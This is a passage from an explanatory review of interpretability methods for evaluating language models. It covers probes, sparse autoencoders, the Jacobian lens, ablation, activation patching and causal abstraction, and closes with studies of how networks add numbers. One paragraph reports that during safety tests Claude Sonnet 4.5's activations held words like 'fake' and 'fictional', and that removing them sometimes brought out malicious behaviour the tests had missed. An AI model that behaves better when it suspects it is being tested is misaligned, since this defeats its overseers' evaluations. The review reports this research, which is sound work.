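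For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't written it once in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which also excluded questions where the model had written another version of the right answer. These results are more surprising if there were many wrong answers to rank. Random scores would put the right answer first one time in five with four wrong answers, and one time in 101 with a hundred.

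The probe had one advantage in the comparison, because it was trained on labelled answers and the external methods had no training. Gekhman and colleagues kept the facts in the test out of the probe's training data, so it can't have memorised the answers. It could still have learned what right answers to such questions tend to look like, which may explain some of the gap.

The practical gain was also small. Choosing whichever of the 1,000 answers the probe scored highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the correct answer was always included among the candidates, accuracy rose to 32.0%, but ensuring this in real use would require already knowing the answer.

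### Is a probe a measure of competence?

Hu and Levy compared a model's answers to prompts with the probabilities it assigns to text. *XCOMPS* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) adds a probe as a third measure and applies all three to the same minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the feature under study. For example, one sentence says that a toaster is used for heating food, and the other says the same of a coffee maker, a refrigerator, a kettle or a wren. The pairs cover 521 concepts in 17 languages.

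He et al. treat the model's answers to prompts as a measure of performance, the probe's results as a measure of competence, and the probabilities as a measure between the two. In Llama 3.1 8B, all three measures were high mainly when the wrong concept was obviously different, as with the wren. The probe's results correlated closely with the probabilities, which suggests that a tester without access to the activations could have learned much the same from the probabilities.

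The probe is not a measure of the model's competence, because it shows only that someone can train a classifier to do the task using the model's activations. The model itself might be unable to use that information. He and colleagues also took the probe's result from whichever layer worked best, which tends to inflate its score, and they describe no control task that would show how much the probe could have learned by itself.

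### Sparse autoencoders

A probe only finds properties that somebody has thought of and labelled. A sparse autoencoder can suggest others. It is a small network that learns to break activations down into a few parts from a very large stock:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. For a list of 512 activations, there might be 32,768 features, of which only 32 are present at any one word. Training adjusts the patterns so that the autoencoder reconstructs the original activations as closely as possible under this limit, without specifying what the features should mean.

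To work out what each feature represents, researchers then collect the passages where it is strongest and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. To check the description, they give it to a language model along with passages that have some words marked, and ask whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. If the model answers correctly, the feature counts as interpretable.

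Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained them on copies of the models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. Although these copies had learned nothing, for the largest model their features scored about as interpretable as those of the trained original. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced each word's input with new random noise every time the word appeared.

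Features in a random network can get good interpretability scores because the network still treats the same word in a similar way each time. A feature that responds only to "serendipitous" is easy to describe, but a network doesn't have to learn anything to produce it. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words. A good interpretability score therefore doesn't show that a feature is the result of learning.

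Bricken and colleagues, however, found in 2023 that the scores did separate trained single-layer networks from random ones, and Heap and colleagues also saw a clear gap in their smallest models. Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders recovered far more meaningful structure from networks trained to play chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language may be different, because many of its concepts are rare and tied to particular words. They don't deny that some features come from learning, but they ask researchers to always include a random network for comparison and to measure how abstract the features are.

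Evaluators can also use features to break a benchmark score down by concept. If the model that got 400 of 500 questions right gets only 26 of the 40 questions that activate a feature for percentages, it may be weak at percentages. If no question activates a feature for negative numbers, the benchmark probably doesn't cover them. But a model that gets 80% of questions right would get 26 or fewer out of 40 about 2% of the time by chance, so around 20 of every 1,000 such groups would look this weak even if the model had no particular weakness. And if the feature responds to the word "percent" and not the concept, it only identifies questions that a text search could have found.

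### Profiles of whole models

Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, want evaluators to report a few general measurements of a model's internal state next to its benchmark scores. One is the lowest average uncertainty the model reaches about the next token as it reads more of a text. Two others describe how evenly the activations vary in different directions. One of these is the participation ratio:

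PR = (1/K) × (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

K is the number of directions. With two directions of equal variance, the ratio is 1. With variances of 9 and 1, it falls to (1/2) × 100/82 ≈ 0.61, because most of the variation lies in one direction.

Across eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, these measurements differed even where benchmark scores were close. Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B scored about the same on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but Qwen's activations varied in far fewer directions. Chakraborty and colleagues infer that the two models use distinct internal strategies, but that doesn't follow, because two networks could carry out the same steps with activations that vary in different numbers of directions.

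It is also unclear how much the measurements add to the scores. Of the nine correlations between three measurements and three benchmarks, only one was statistically significant, but all nine were negative and seven were between −0.65 and −0.75. With only eight models, even correlations that strong are hard to tell from chance, so the lack of significance is weak evidence that the measurements and scores are unrelated. Less uncertain models did better on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but the correlation between uncertainty and score shrank from −0.80 to −0.29 and was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for model size.

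### Words a model is disposed to say

A more direct way of reading activations is to translate them into words. In its last layer, a Transformer multiplies the activations by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Applying that matrix to an earlier layer often gives nonsense, because the layers in between change how the network represents things. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with a method they call the Jacobian lens:

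J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(earlier)

The fraction is a derivative that measures how much the final activations, at the same token or a later one, change in response to a small change in the earlier activations. Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 texts, so J captures an activation's general effect on the model's output rather than its effect in one sentence. They multiply an activation by J, apply the usual last step and read off the highest-scoring words.

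When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect deeply, the words "halfway" and "done" appeared in its middle layers, although neither was in the prompt or the answer. When the model had to compute 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, the lens showed 9 and then 7. The model wrote out no reasoning from which these words and numbers could have been read.

The lens could help evaluators assess models that recognise when they are being tested. During some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the activations even though the model didn't write them. Removing these representations sometimes brought out malicious behaviour that the test had otherwise missed.

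Gurnee and colleagues call the lens imperfect. It only finds concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic invited, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues write that the representations the lens finds account for less than 10% of the variation in any layer. The model may therefore have detected that a situation is fake even if "fake" doesn't appear in the lens's output. Gurnee and colleagues were studying their own company's model, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of their findings on an open model.

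### Information that a model doesn't use

Suppose one layer of a network passes on two numbers, and the later layers compute the answer from the first and ignore the second. A probe could read the second number perfectly, even though changing it would not affect the answer. Millière cites evidence of this problem from Elazar and colleagues (2021), who removed particular linguistic information from a model's activations and found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the removal hurt the model's predictions.

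A model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use, either because it is left over from the input or because it correlates with something the model does use. For example, a probe for part of speech will partly succeed on any activations that preserve the identity of each word, whether or not the model uses parts of speech to predict the next word.

A model can also use information for one purpose but not another. While Claude read a passage in Spanish, the Jacobian lens showed a representation of "Spanish", which Gurnee and colleagues replaced with the one for "French". Claude then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and it gave the franc as the country's old currency. But it still continued the passage in Spanish.

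## How do interventions identify the computation behind an answer?

Researchers change a model's internal representations to find which parts of the model affect an answer and to test ideas about what those parts compute. For example, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the representation of "Spanish" inside Claude with the one for "French", and could then tell which answers depended on the "Spanish" representation.

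### Removing a part

The simplest intervention is ablation, which means disabling part of the network and measuring what the model can no longer do. The main parts of a Transformer layer are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP block, which transforms the information at each position. To ablate a head, researchers replace its activations with zeros, their average over many texts, or values from another input.

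Suppose a model chooses the right verb form in 95% of sentences, but in only 55% after researchers ablate one attention head. The model needs that head to choose verb forms well, but perhaps only because it needs the head for every task. The researchers should therefore also ablate randomly chosen heads for comparison, and test the model on unrelated tasks with the original head ablated. If ablating a head doesn't lower accuracy, the intact model may still use that head to choose the verb form, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a missing one.

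Amnesic probing removes a piece of information instead of a part. Elazar and colleagues (2021) introduced it to test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property, such as whether a word is a noun, has a list of weights w, which gives a direction in the activations. The method subtracts whatever lies along that direction from the activations h:

h(new) = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

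Here h · w multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. If w is (1, 1), the probe adds two activations. For a word with activations 5 and 1, the formula subtracts 3 from each and leaves 2 and −2. Their sum is zero, so the probe can't use it, but their difference is still 4, so any information stored in the difference remains. A new probe might find the property along another direction, so researchers repeat the process until linear probes fail. Then they check whether the model has become worse at predicting words.

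Elazar and colleagues found that BERT depended to varying degrees on parts of speech, grammatical relations and types of names. When they removed one of these properties in an early layer, BERT could often recover it in a later one. In *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) think BERT probably also encodes these properties in nonlinear ways that the method misses. Unchanged predictions therefore don't prove that a model ignores a property. Worse predictions don't prove that it uses the property either, because the removal may have damaged something else.

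### Copying an activation from one run to another

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run of the same model. Take two sentence openings that differ only in the number of the subject:

- "The key to the cabinets", which should continue with "is" (the clean input)
- "The keys to the cabinets", which should continue with "are" (the corrupted input)

Researchers run the model on both inputs and record its preference, which is its score for "is" minus its score for "are". They then run the corrupted input again, but replace one activation, such as the output of one attention head at one word, with its value from the clean run. The rest of the computation continues as usual.

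Here is the calculation with invented numbers. The preference is 3 on the clean input, −2 on the corrupted input, and 2 on the corrupted input with the patch. The share of the preference that the patch restored is:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 4/5 = 0.8

After the patch, the model assigns "is" about seven times the probability of "are" (e² ≈ 7.4), although its input contains "keys". The copied activation must carry information about the subject's number that later layers use to predict the verb.

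This doesn't mean that 80% of the computation happens there, because the same information may pass through several layers in turn, and patching any one of them could restore 0.8. The result also depends only on the differences between the two inputs. Both openings call for a verb, so this comparison can't identify the parts that make the model produce a verb.

The ratio can be misleading when the two inputs produce similar preferences. If the clean, corrupted and patched preferences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, the share "restored" is 400%. Barez and colleagues point out this fault and mention a newer version of the measure that stays between 0 and 1.

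Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and the two directions can give different results. Suppose a model answers "is" whenever at least one of two heads signals a singular subject. Restoring either head in the corrupted run brings back "is", but corrupting just one in the clean run changes nothing. If the model needs both signals, the results are reversed. A researcher who patches in only one direction could therefore miss heads that matter.

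### From parts to circuits

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular computation. A program can find one automatically by starting at the output and working backwards, patching one connection at a time and dropping those with little effect. This is slow because each connection needs its own run. A faster method estimates every connection's effect from two ordinary runs and one calculation of derivatives, but the estimates can be wrong when parts interact.

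A well-known circuit continues repeated patterns. After the tokens A B C A B, it predicts C. One head adds information about each token to the next position, so the position of C contains information about B. When the model reaches the second B, a second head, called an induction head, attends to that position and copies C. These two kinds of head are enough to produce the behaviour in a two-layer network without MLP blocks. In larger models, the mechanism is more complicated.

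Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablating it and checking whether the behaviour disappears, then ablating everything else and checking whether the behaviour remains. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in the behaviour. The rest of the network may handle unusual cases or provide a backup.

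### What interventions found about grammar

Behavioural tests can establish how often a model gets subject-verb agreement right. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), Finlayson and colleagues used interventions to study how GPT-2 and two other models produce this agreement. They found two distinct mechanisms, depending on the structure of the sentence, and the models used similar sets of neurons for sentences with similar structures. A single accuracy figure for agreement would therefore combine the results of two mechanisms, and a model could be reliable when it uses one but not the other.

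Lasri and colleagues (2022) applied amnesic probing to grammatical number in BERT. They found that BERT relied on a linear encoding of number to choose the verb form, and that it encoded number separately for nouns and verbs.

*CausalGym* (2024), by Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, compared methods for finding such encodings across many grammatical tasks. They judged each method by how much the model's behaviour changed when they intervened on what the method found. The most effective was distributed alignment search, which trains a direction in the activations so that swapping its value between two sentences also swaps the model's answers. In our example, swapping the values for "key" and "keys" should swap "is" and "are". The direction can involve many neurons, none of which represents number by itself.

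The researchers then tracked how a one-billion-parameter model learned two harder phenomena during training. One was the rule that a word like "ever" needs something like a negative before it, as in "No student has ever left". The model learned the mechanisms for both in distinct stages, not gradually.

The other was the filler-gap dependency. In "Who did the teacher praise?", the filler "who" is the object of "praise" but appears at the front of the sentence, leaving a gap after the verb. The relative clause in "the boy who the teacher praised" has a similar gap. A model could learn each construction separately or use one mechanism for both, and it might score equally well either way.

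In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) tested whether language models process different filler-gap constructions in similar ways. They trained directions on one construction and checked whether swapping activations along them also worked in others. They concluded that the models had learned similar abstract analyses of the constructions, as linguistic theories would suggest, though how much the constructions shared depended on their frequency, the type of filler and the surrounding context. Success on a new construction is better evidence than success on the one used for training, because a direction that only fitted quirks of the training sentences should not transfer.

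### Testing a proposed algorithm

Finding where a model stores the subject's number doesn't reveal the whole procedure. Researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. They match each intermediate result of the algorithm with a set of activations, then check whether changing those activations has the effect the algorithm predicts.

A network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, might first add a and b and then add c, or first add b and c and then add a. The two algorithms always give the same answer. Researchers can tell them apart by running the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 9, then replacing the activations thought to hold the intermediate sum in the first run with those from the second.

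| What the copied activations hold | Value copied in | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 4 + 5 = 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| b + c | 5 + 9 = 14 | 1 + 14 = 15 |

This is called an interchange intervention. An answer of 12 supports the first algorithm. It is also hard to explain as damage from the intervention, because 12 is not the answer to either original sum. Researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of cases where the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

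In a related method, causal scrubbing, researchers swap activations in ways that should not change the answer if their proposed algorithm is right. For example, if the network uses only the sum a + b, replacing the activations from 1 + 2 with those from 0 + 3 should leave its answer the same. If the answer changes, either the proposed algorithm is incomplete or the researchers have misjudged what the activations hold.

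### A competence score based on interventions

Davies and colleagues adapted interchange intervention accuracy into a measure of competence. They begin with a causal model of the task, which specifies the properties that should affect the answer. For example, completing "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light" with "device" depends on the relation between a thing and its category. A representation of another relation, such as part to whole, should not affect the answer.

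One study compared BERT with the similar model RoBERTa on 14 tasks, each about a different relation. The researchers trained probes to detect the relations in a model's last layer, then changed the activations just enough to make a probe's prediction wrong, altering each by at most 0.1. A competent model's answers should change when the intervention targets the relation the task is about, and stay the same when it targets any of the other 13. The competence score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the model's behaviour matches this expectation on average.

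| | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.3099 | 0.3094 |
| Average competence score | 0.381 | 0.334 |

The models were equally accurate, but BERT had the higher competence score on 12 of the 14 tasks. Davies and colleagues suggest that partial competence could explain why both models do well with some prompts and fail when the wording changes.

A high score may not mean that a model uses the relevant relation. The baseline is 1/14, or about 0.07, the score of a model whose answers changed after every intervention, and both models did much better than that. This baseline implies that all 14 interventions count equally. If they do, a model whose answers never changed would score 13/14, or about 0.93, without using the relevant relation at all. Reporting the two kinds of intervention separately would avoid this problem.

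Millière and Rathkopf define competence by what a system can do under fair conditions. Davies and colleagues instead count a model as competent if it uses the properties listed in the task's causal model, so their score depends partly on how the model reaches its answers. A model that used some other property could be just as reliable and still score lower. The argument for this stricter definition is that models that use the right properties tend to cope better with new kinds of input. The results offer only tentative support, because although BERT's advantage in competence tended to be larger on tasks where its advantage in accuracy was larger, the correlation across the 14 tasks (0.51) was not quite significant (p = 0.064).

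### What a benchmark depends on inside a model

Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks by how they rank models. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) instead compared benchmarks within one model by removing weights associated with an ability and recording which scores fell. They listed ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning and long-term knowledge, and had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Ten volunteers checked a sample and matched the questions to the intended ability 92.2% of the time.

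For each ability, the researchers estimated how much each weight mattered:

importance = |derivative of the loss with respect to the weight × the weight|

This approximates how much the loss on that ability's questions would change if the weight were zero. They set the top 1.024% of MLP weights to zero and ran the damaged model on ten benchmarks. The Ability Impact Score is the share of the model's advantage over guessing that it lost:

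impact = (original score − score after ablation) / (original score − chance score)

A model that falls from 80% to 69% on questions with four options has an impact score of (80 − 69)/(80 − 25) = 0.2. Here are some of Llama 3.1 8B's impact scores on GSM8K (maths), LogiQA (logic) and HumanEval (programming).

| Ability whose weights were removed | GSM8K | LogiQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | −0.003 | 0.227 |
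| Deductive reasoning | 0.075 | 0.019 | 0.047 |
| Long-term knowledge | 0.091 | −0.010 | 0.266 |
| Relations between things | 0.087 | −0.007 | 0.328 |
| Temporal reasoning | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.243 |

Removing the weights for long-term knowledge lowered the GSM8K score more than removing those for quantitative reasoning. On LogiQA, removing the weights for temporal reasoning lowered the score more than removing those for deduction. Kim and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks draw on several abilities and that labels such as "math" or "logic" don't adequately describe what the benchmarks measure.

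It is doubtful that the method isolates the abilities, though. It would be odd if programming depended five times as much on temporal reasoning as on deduction. A program can fail because of one wrong character, so almost any damage to the model might lower the HumanEval score. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights would test this, but Kim and colleagues describe no such control. The results also depend heavily on which weights are removed. When they removed the top weights for quantitative reasoning from the whole network instead of only the MLP blocks, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77% to 9%, and the model's answers could become incoherent.

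Some of the other evidence is weak too. The negative scores on LogiQA, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that irrelevant abilities can hurt performance, are at most 1% of the model's advantage over guessing and could easily be noise. The published figures are also inconsistent. In one table, accuracy on a question-answering benchmark falls from 17.9% to 12.0% after an ablation, which would be an impact of 0.33, but another table gives the impact as 0.088.

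They also report that three models have broadly similar profiles, with an average similarity of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this score is weak evidence of similarity, because the same formula can give opposite profiles a higher one. If a benchmark depended on two abilities in the proportions 80% to 20% in one model and 20% to 80% in another, the similarity would be 0.72.

Ablation can show that a model uses the same weights to answer a benchmark and a set of other questions, which correlations between models' scores can't show. But Kim and colleagues would need random controls and repeated runs to show that those weights correspond to the abilities they name.

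### Can several explanations fit the same network?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?* (2025), Méloux and colleagues studied networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the behaviour of one network, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. Several algorithms also passed the causal tests, and one algorithm could match different sets of activations.

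If two attention heads are redundant, so that either is enough to produce "is", a circuit with only one of them passes a test of sufficiency. This is true whichever head the circuit includes, but in both cases it doesn't describe everything the network does.

An explanation can be useful without being unique. If two circuits both predict how the model will behave on new sentences and after new interventions, an evaluator who only wants to predict or control the model may not need to choose between them. To find out whether the model uses a particular algorithm, researchers need an intervention for which the candidates predict different answers, like the one that separated the two ways of adding three numbers.

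Researchers may revise even careful explanations of how a network computes its answers. Barez and colleagues describe a series of studies of networks trained on group operations from abstract algebra. One team proposed an account of the learned algorithm in 2023, a second called it incomplete and offered an alternative in 2024, and a third argued in 2025 that both were incomplete and proposed a broader account. Barez and colleagues recommend treating such findings as the best explanation of the current evidence rather than the definitive one.

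Sutter and colleagues (2025) raise a more fundamental problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. To test an algorithm, researchers need a map between its intermediate results and the network's activations. They usually assume this map is linear, but causal abstraction doesn't require that. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, a powerful enough nonlinear map can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights. These models couldn't do the task, which was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

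As with powerful probes, the map itself can perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network. Limiting the map to linear functions makes this harder, but assumes that the network represents things linearly. If it doesn't, researchers could reject the right algorithm. They can partly guard against the map performing the computation by running the same analysis on a random network and by testing the map on types of input it wasn't trained on. An algorithm that fits the trained network under these conditions, but not the random one, has much better support.

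A third objection is that interventions can create activations that never occur naturally. In the agreement example, the patched run combines an activation from "key" with others from "keys". Later layers may process this mixture differently from any real sentence, so the effect could come from the intervention itself. Setting an activation to zero can be even more disruptive if its normal values are never close to zero.

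Using values from a real run and keeping the changes small both reduce the risk of artefacts, although a patched run can still combine realistic parts in an unrealistic way. Researchers can also check whether different interventions give the same result. If patching, swapping a learned direction and removing information about grammatical number all affect the verb as predicted, artefacts could explain the results only if each intervention happened to produce the same misleading effect. A specific predicted result, such as the answer 12 in the addition example, is also more convincing than a general drop in accuracy, which many kinds of damage could cause.

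### Current standards and limits

Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often report hand-picked examples, leave out simple comparisons and use measures that can't be compared across methods. They propose judging explanations in five ways. Here is how their proposal would apply to a claim that a few heads are responsible for subject-verb agreement:

| Standard | What researchers would check |
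|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether the heads with the highest estimated importance have the largest effects when patched |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the heads explain, and on what share of sentences |
| Stability | Whether rewording the sentences or repeating the analysis with other settings gives the same heads |
| Causal validity | Whether the heads are necessary, sufficient and specific to agreement, compared with equally many random heads |
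| Human interpretability | Whether the explanation helps people predict the model's answers to new sentences |

Specificity is the size of an intervention's effect on the target behaviour divided by the total size of its effects on that behaviour and a set of others. If ablating the heads lowers the preference for the right verb by 2 and changes each of four unrelated measures by 0.5, specificity is 2/(2 + 4 × 0.5) = 0.5. The result depends on which unrelated behaviours the researchers include. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their measures aren't the only reasonable ones, that any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary, and that checking all five standards takes a lot of resources.

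The computation required grows quickly with the size of the model. Kim and colleagues could profile a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters in a few hours on specialised processors. Some newer methods first train a more readable replacement for parts of the network, then look for circuits in the replacement. Training one for a 9-billion-parameter model can take thousands of processor-hours, and the replacement may produce the same outputs as the original through a different computation. Most methods explain the choice of a single token, but a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers.

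Many current models send each token through only a few of their many small MLP blocks, called experts. In these models, patching one activation can change which experts later layers use, so it is hard to separate the effect of the copied information from the effect of switching experts. Outside researchers also rarely have the access to leading models that these methods need.

A failure to find a mechanism is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and finds no circuit for deception. There could still be one in the other 70%. They recommend that researchers state how much they examined, for instance by reporting that they found no such circuit among the 10% of connections with the highest estimated importance.

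## What has been found inside models on tasks they pass?

Addition is a good task for comparing a score with the process behind it, because people know several ways to add and can check every answer. A stored table of sums and a child with a pencil can both get every two-digit addition right using different methods. Researchers began by studying networks small enough to analyze almost completely.

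### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, totals wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained one-layer Transformers to add modulo 113, where totals restart from 0 at 113. They trained the networks on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The networks soon got all of these right but did badly on the other pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, their accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

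A network that only stored its training pairs could not do this, so the score is good evidence of a general method. It doesn't reveal which one. From the weights and activations of their main network, Nanda and colleagues worked out that it turns each number into an angle and adds the angles, using identities such as this one:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

Here w sets how far around the circle each step of 1 goes. The network then gives every possible answer c a score:

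score(c) = sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over several values of w

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. If the network used only one circle, with 113 small steps to a full turn, the answer next to the right one would score 0.998, and a little noise could push it above the right answer. The main network used five circles with larger steps. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbour about −2.

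Interventions supported this explanation. When the researchers replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five waves, the loss fell. When they instead removed the directions in the activations that carry the waves, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 (ln 113) a network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

The researchers could also see the network building its general method between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. Accuracy on those pairs jumped later, as the network lost its memorised answers. Millière and Rathkopf cite this interference from memorised answers as a reason not to equate failure with missing competence. However, the researchers could track the method's growth only because they already knew which five circles the finished network would use, and they could not predict when the jump would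 come.

### Two algorithms with perfect scores

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two networks that added modulo 59 with 100% accuracy. One, an ordinary one-layer Transformer, used the rotation method, which they call the Clock algorithm. The other, in which they had fixed the attention to give every position the same weight, used a different method, the Pizza algorithm.

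The Pizza algorithm places the two numbers on a circle and finds their midpoint. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 3 and 6 + 10 both equal 4. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the midpoint of 6 and 10 lies towards 8, on the same line through the centre. In general, pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line, so a network can find the sum by identifying that line. The Clock algorithm has to multiply values that depend on the two inputs, which attention can do, while the Pizza algorithm only needs absolute values.

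The method has trouble with opposite numbers. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 have different sums, but both midpoints are at the centre of the clock. The formula for the Pizza algorithm's scores shows the same weakness:

score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The part before the multiplication sign is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle, so all the scores shrink and the right answer's score is barely higher than the others. The Clock algorithm has no such term. Zhong and colleagues found that the Pizza network's score for the right answer depended on the difference between a and b. After they removed all but one circle from its representation of the numbers, accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it was zero for certain differences between a and b. The intact network avoided these errors by combining several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are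 usually not opposite on another.

The perfect score correctly predicted that both intact networks would keep adding correctly. Knowing the algorithm also made it possible to predict how damaged networks would behave, including which pairs they would get wrong. Someone who uses only the intact networks has no reason to prefer either algorithm.

Networks can also solve the task without using either algorithm. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that reached 100% accuracy represented numbers on circles at all, and only 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers did. Zhong and colleagues left most of the other solutions unexplained.

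*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one more abstract algorithm. In both, groups of neurons respond to numbers at roughly regular intervals. For example, one neuron in a Pizza network responds strongly to numbers about four apart. Several groups with different spacings can together identify a single answer, much as 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. The two networks do the same thing at this level of description, but the description alone doesn't predict that only the Pizza network will have trouble with opposite numbers.

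### Rotations in language models

Language models learn to add from general text. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" found that the models it studied represent a number as a position on a line and on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The paper calls this arrangement a helix, the shape made by combining a line with a circle. For 36 + 59, 36 is at six tenths of a turn on the period-10 circle and 59 is at nine tenths. Adding the angles gives one full turn and five tenths, so the answer ends in 5. On the period-100 circle, the same calculation gives 95 hundredths of a turn. That circle could identify the answer by itself, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6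 degrees apart on it. They are 36 degrees apart on the period-10 circle, which makes the last digit much easier to read.

In GPT-J, the model studied most closely, attention heads copy the helices for the two numbers to the end of the prompt, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran it on a sum with a different first number and replaced the activations for that number. They compared several replacements by how much each raised the score of the original sum's answer:

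| Replacement | Increase in the answer's score |
|---|---|
| The actual activations for the original number | 8.34 |
| The fitted helix | 7.21 |
| The circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which the activations vary most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial in the number | 3.09 |

The helix had 86% of the effect of the actual activations. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. The researchers then modelled the inputs to the most important 1% of neurons with waves of the same periods, and got about 75% of the performance they got with the actual inputs.

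In "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition", Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step where GPT-J combines the two numbers' helices into one. They suspect that it uses trigonometric identities there, as in the Clock algorithm, but the Pizza algorithm shows that a network can add numbers on circles in other ways. The evidence that GPT-J represents numbers and sums as helices is therefore stronger than the evidence that it follows the full Clock algorithm.

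### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They examined individual neurons while the models added, subtracted, multiplied and divided. For 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Each neuron slightly raises the right answer's score, directly or through later layers, and these effects add up.

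Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics rather than a robust algorithm or a memory of individual sums. For each operation, they selected 200 important neurons in each of 16 layers and matched 91% of them to a heuristic. The standard for a match was loose, requiring only about 60% overlap between the problems that activated the neuron and those the heuristic covers.

They tested the heuristics by disabling the associated neurons. Disabling every neuron of one heuristic type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems where that heuristic applied, and by less on other problems. They also used each problem's numbers to choose which neurons to disable. Accuracy fell much further when they disabled neurons whose heuristics applied to the problem than when they disabled the same number whose heuristics didn't. These interventions are good evidence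 that the neurons affect the answers in roughly the way their labels describe.

In the study, the attention heads and MLP blocks identified as the arithmetic circuit account for 96% of the model's score for the right answer on problems it had already solved. This figure locates the calculation but doesn't measure what share of answers the heuristics explain.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model, adds numbers. They replaced parts of the network with a substitute that is easier to interpret and followed the connections between its features. For 36 + 59, they found two paths that work in parallel.

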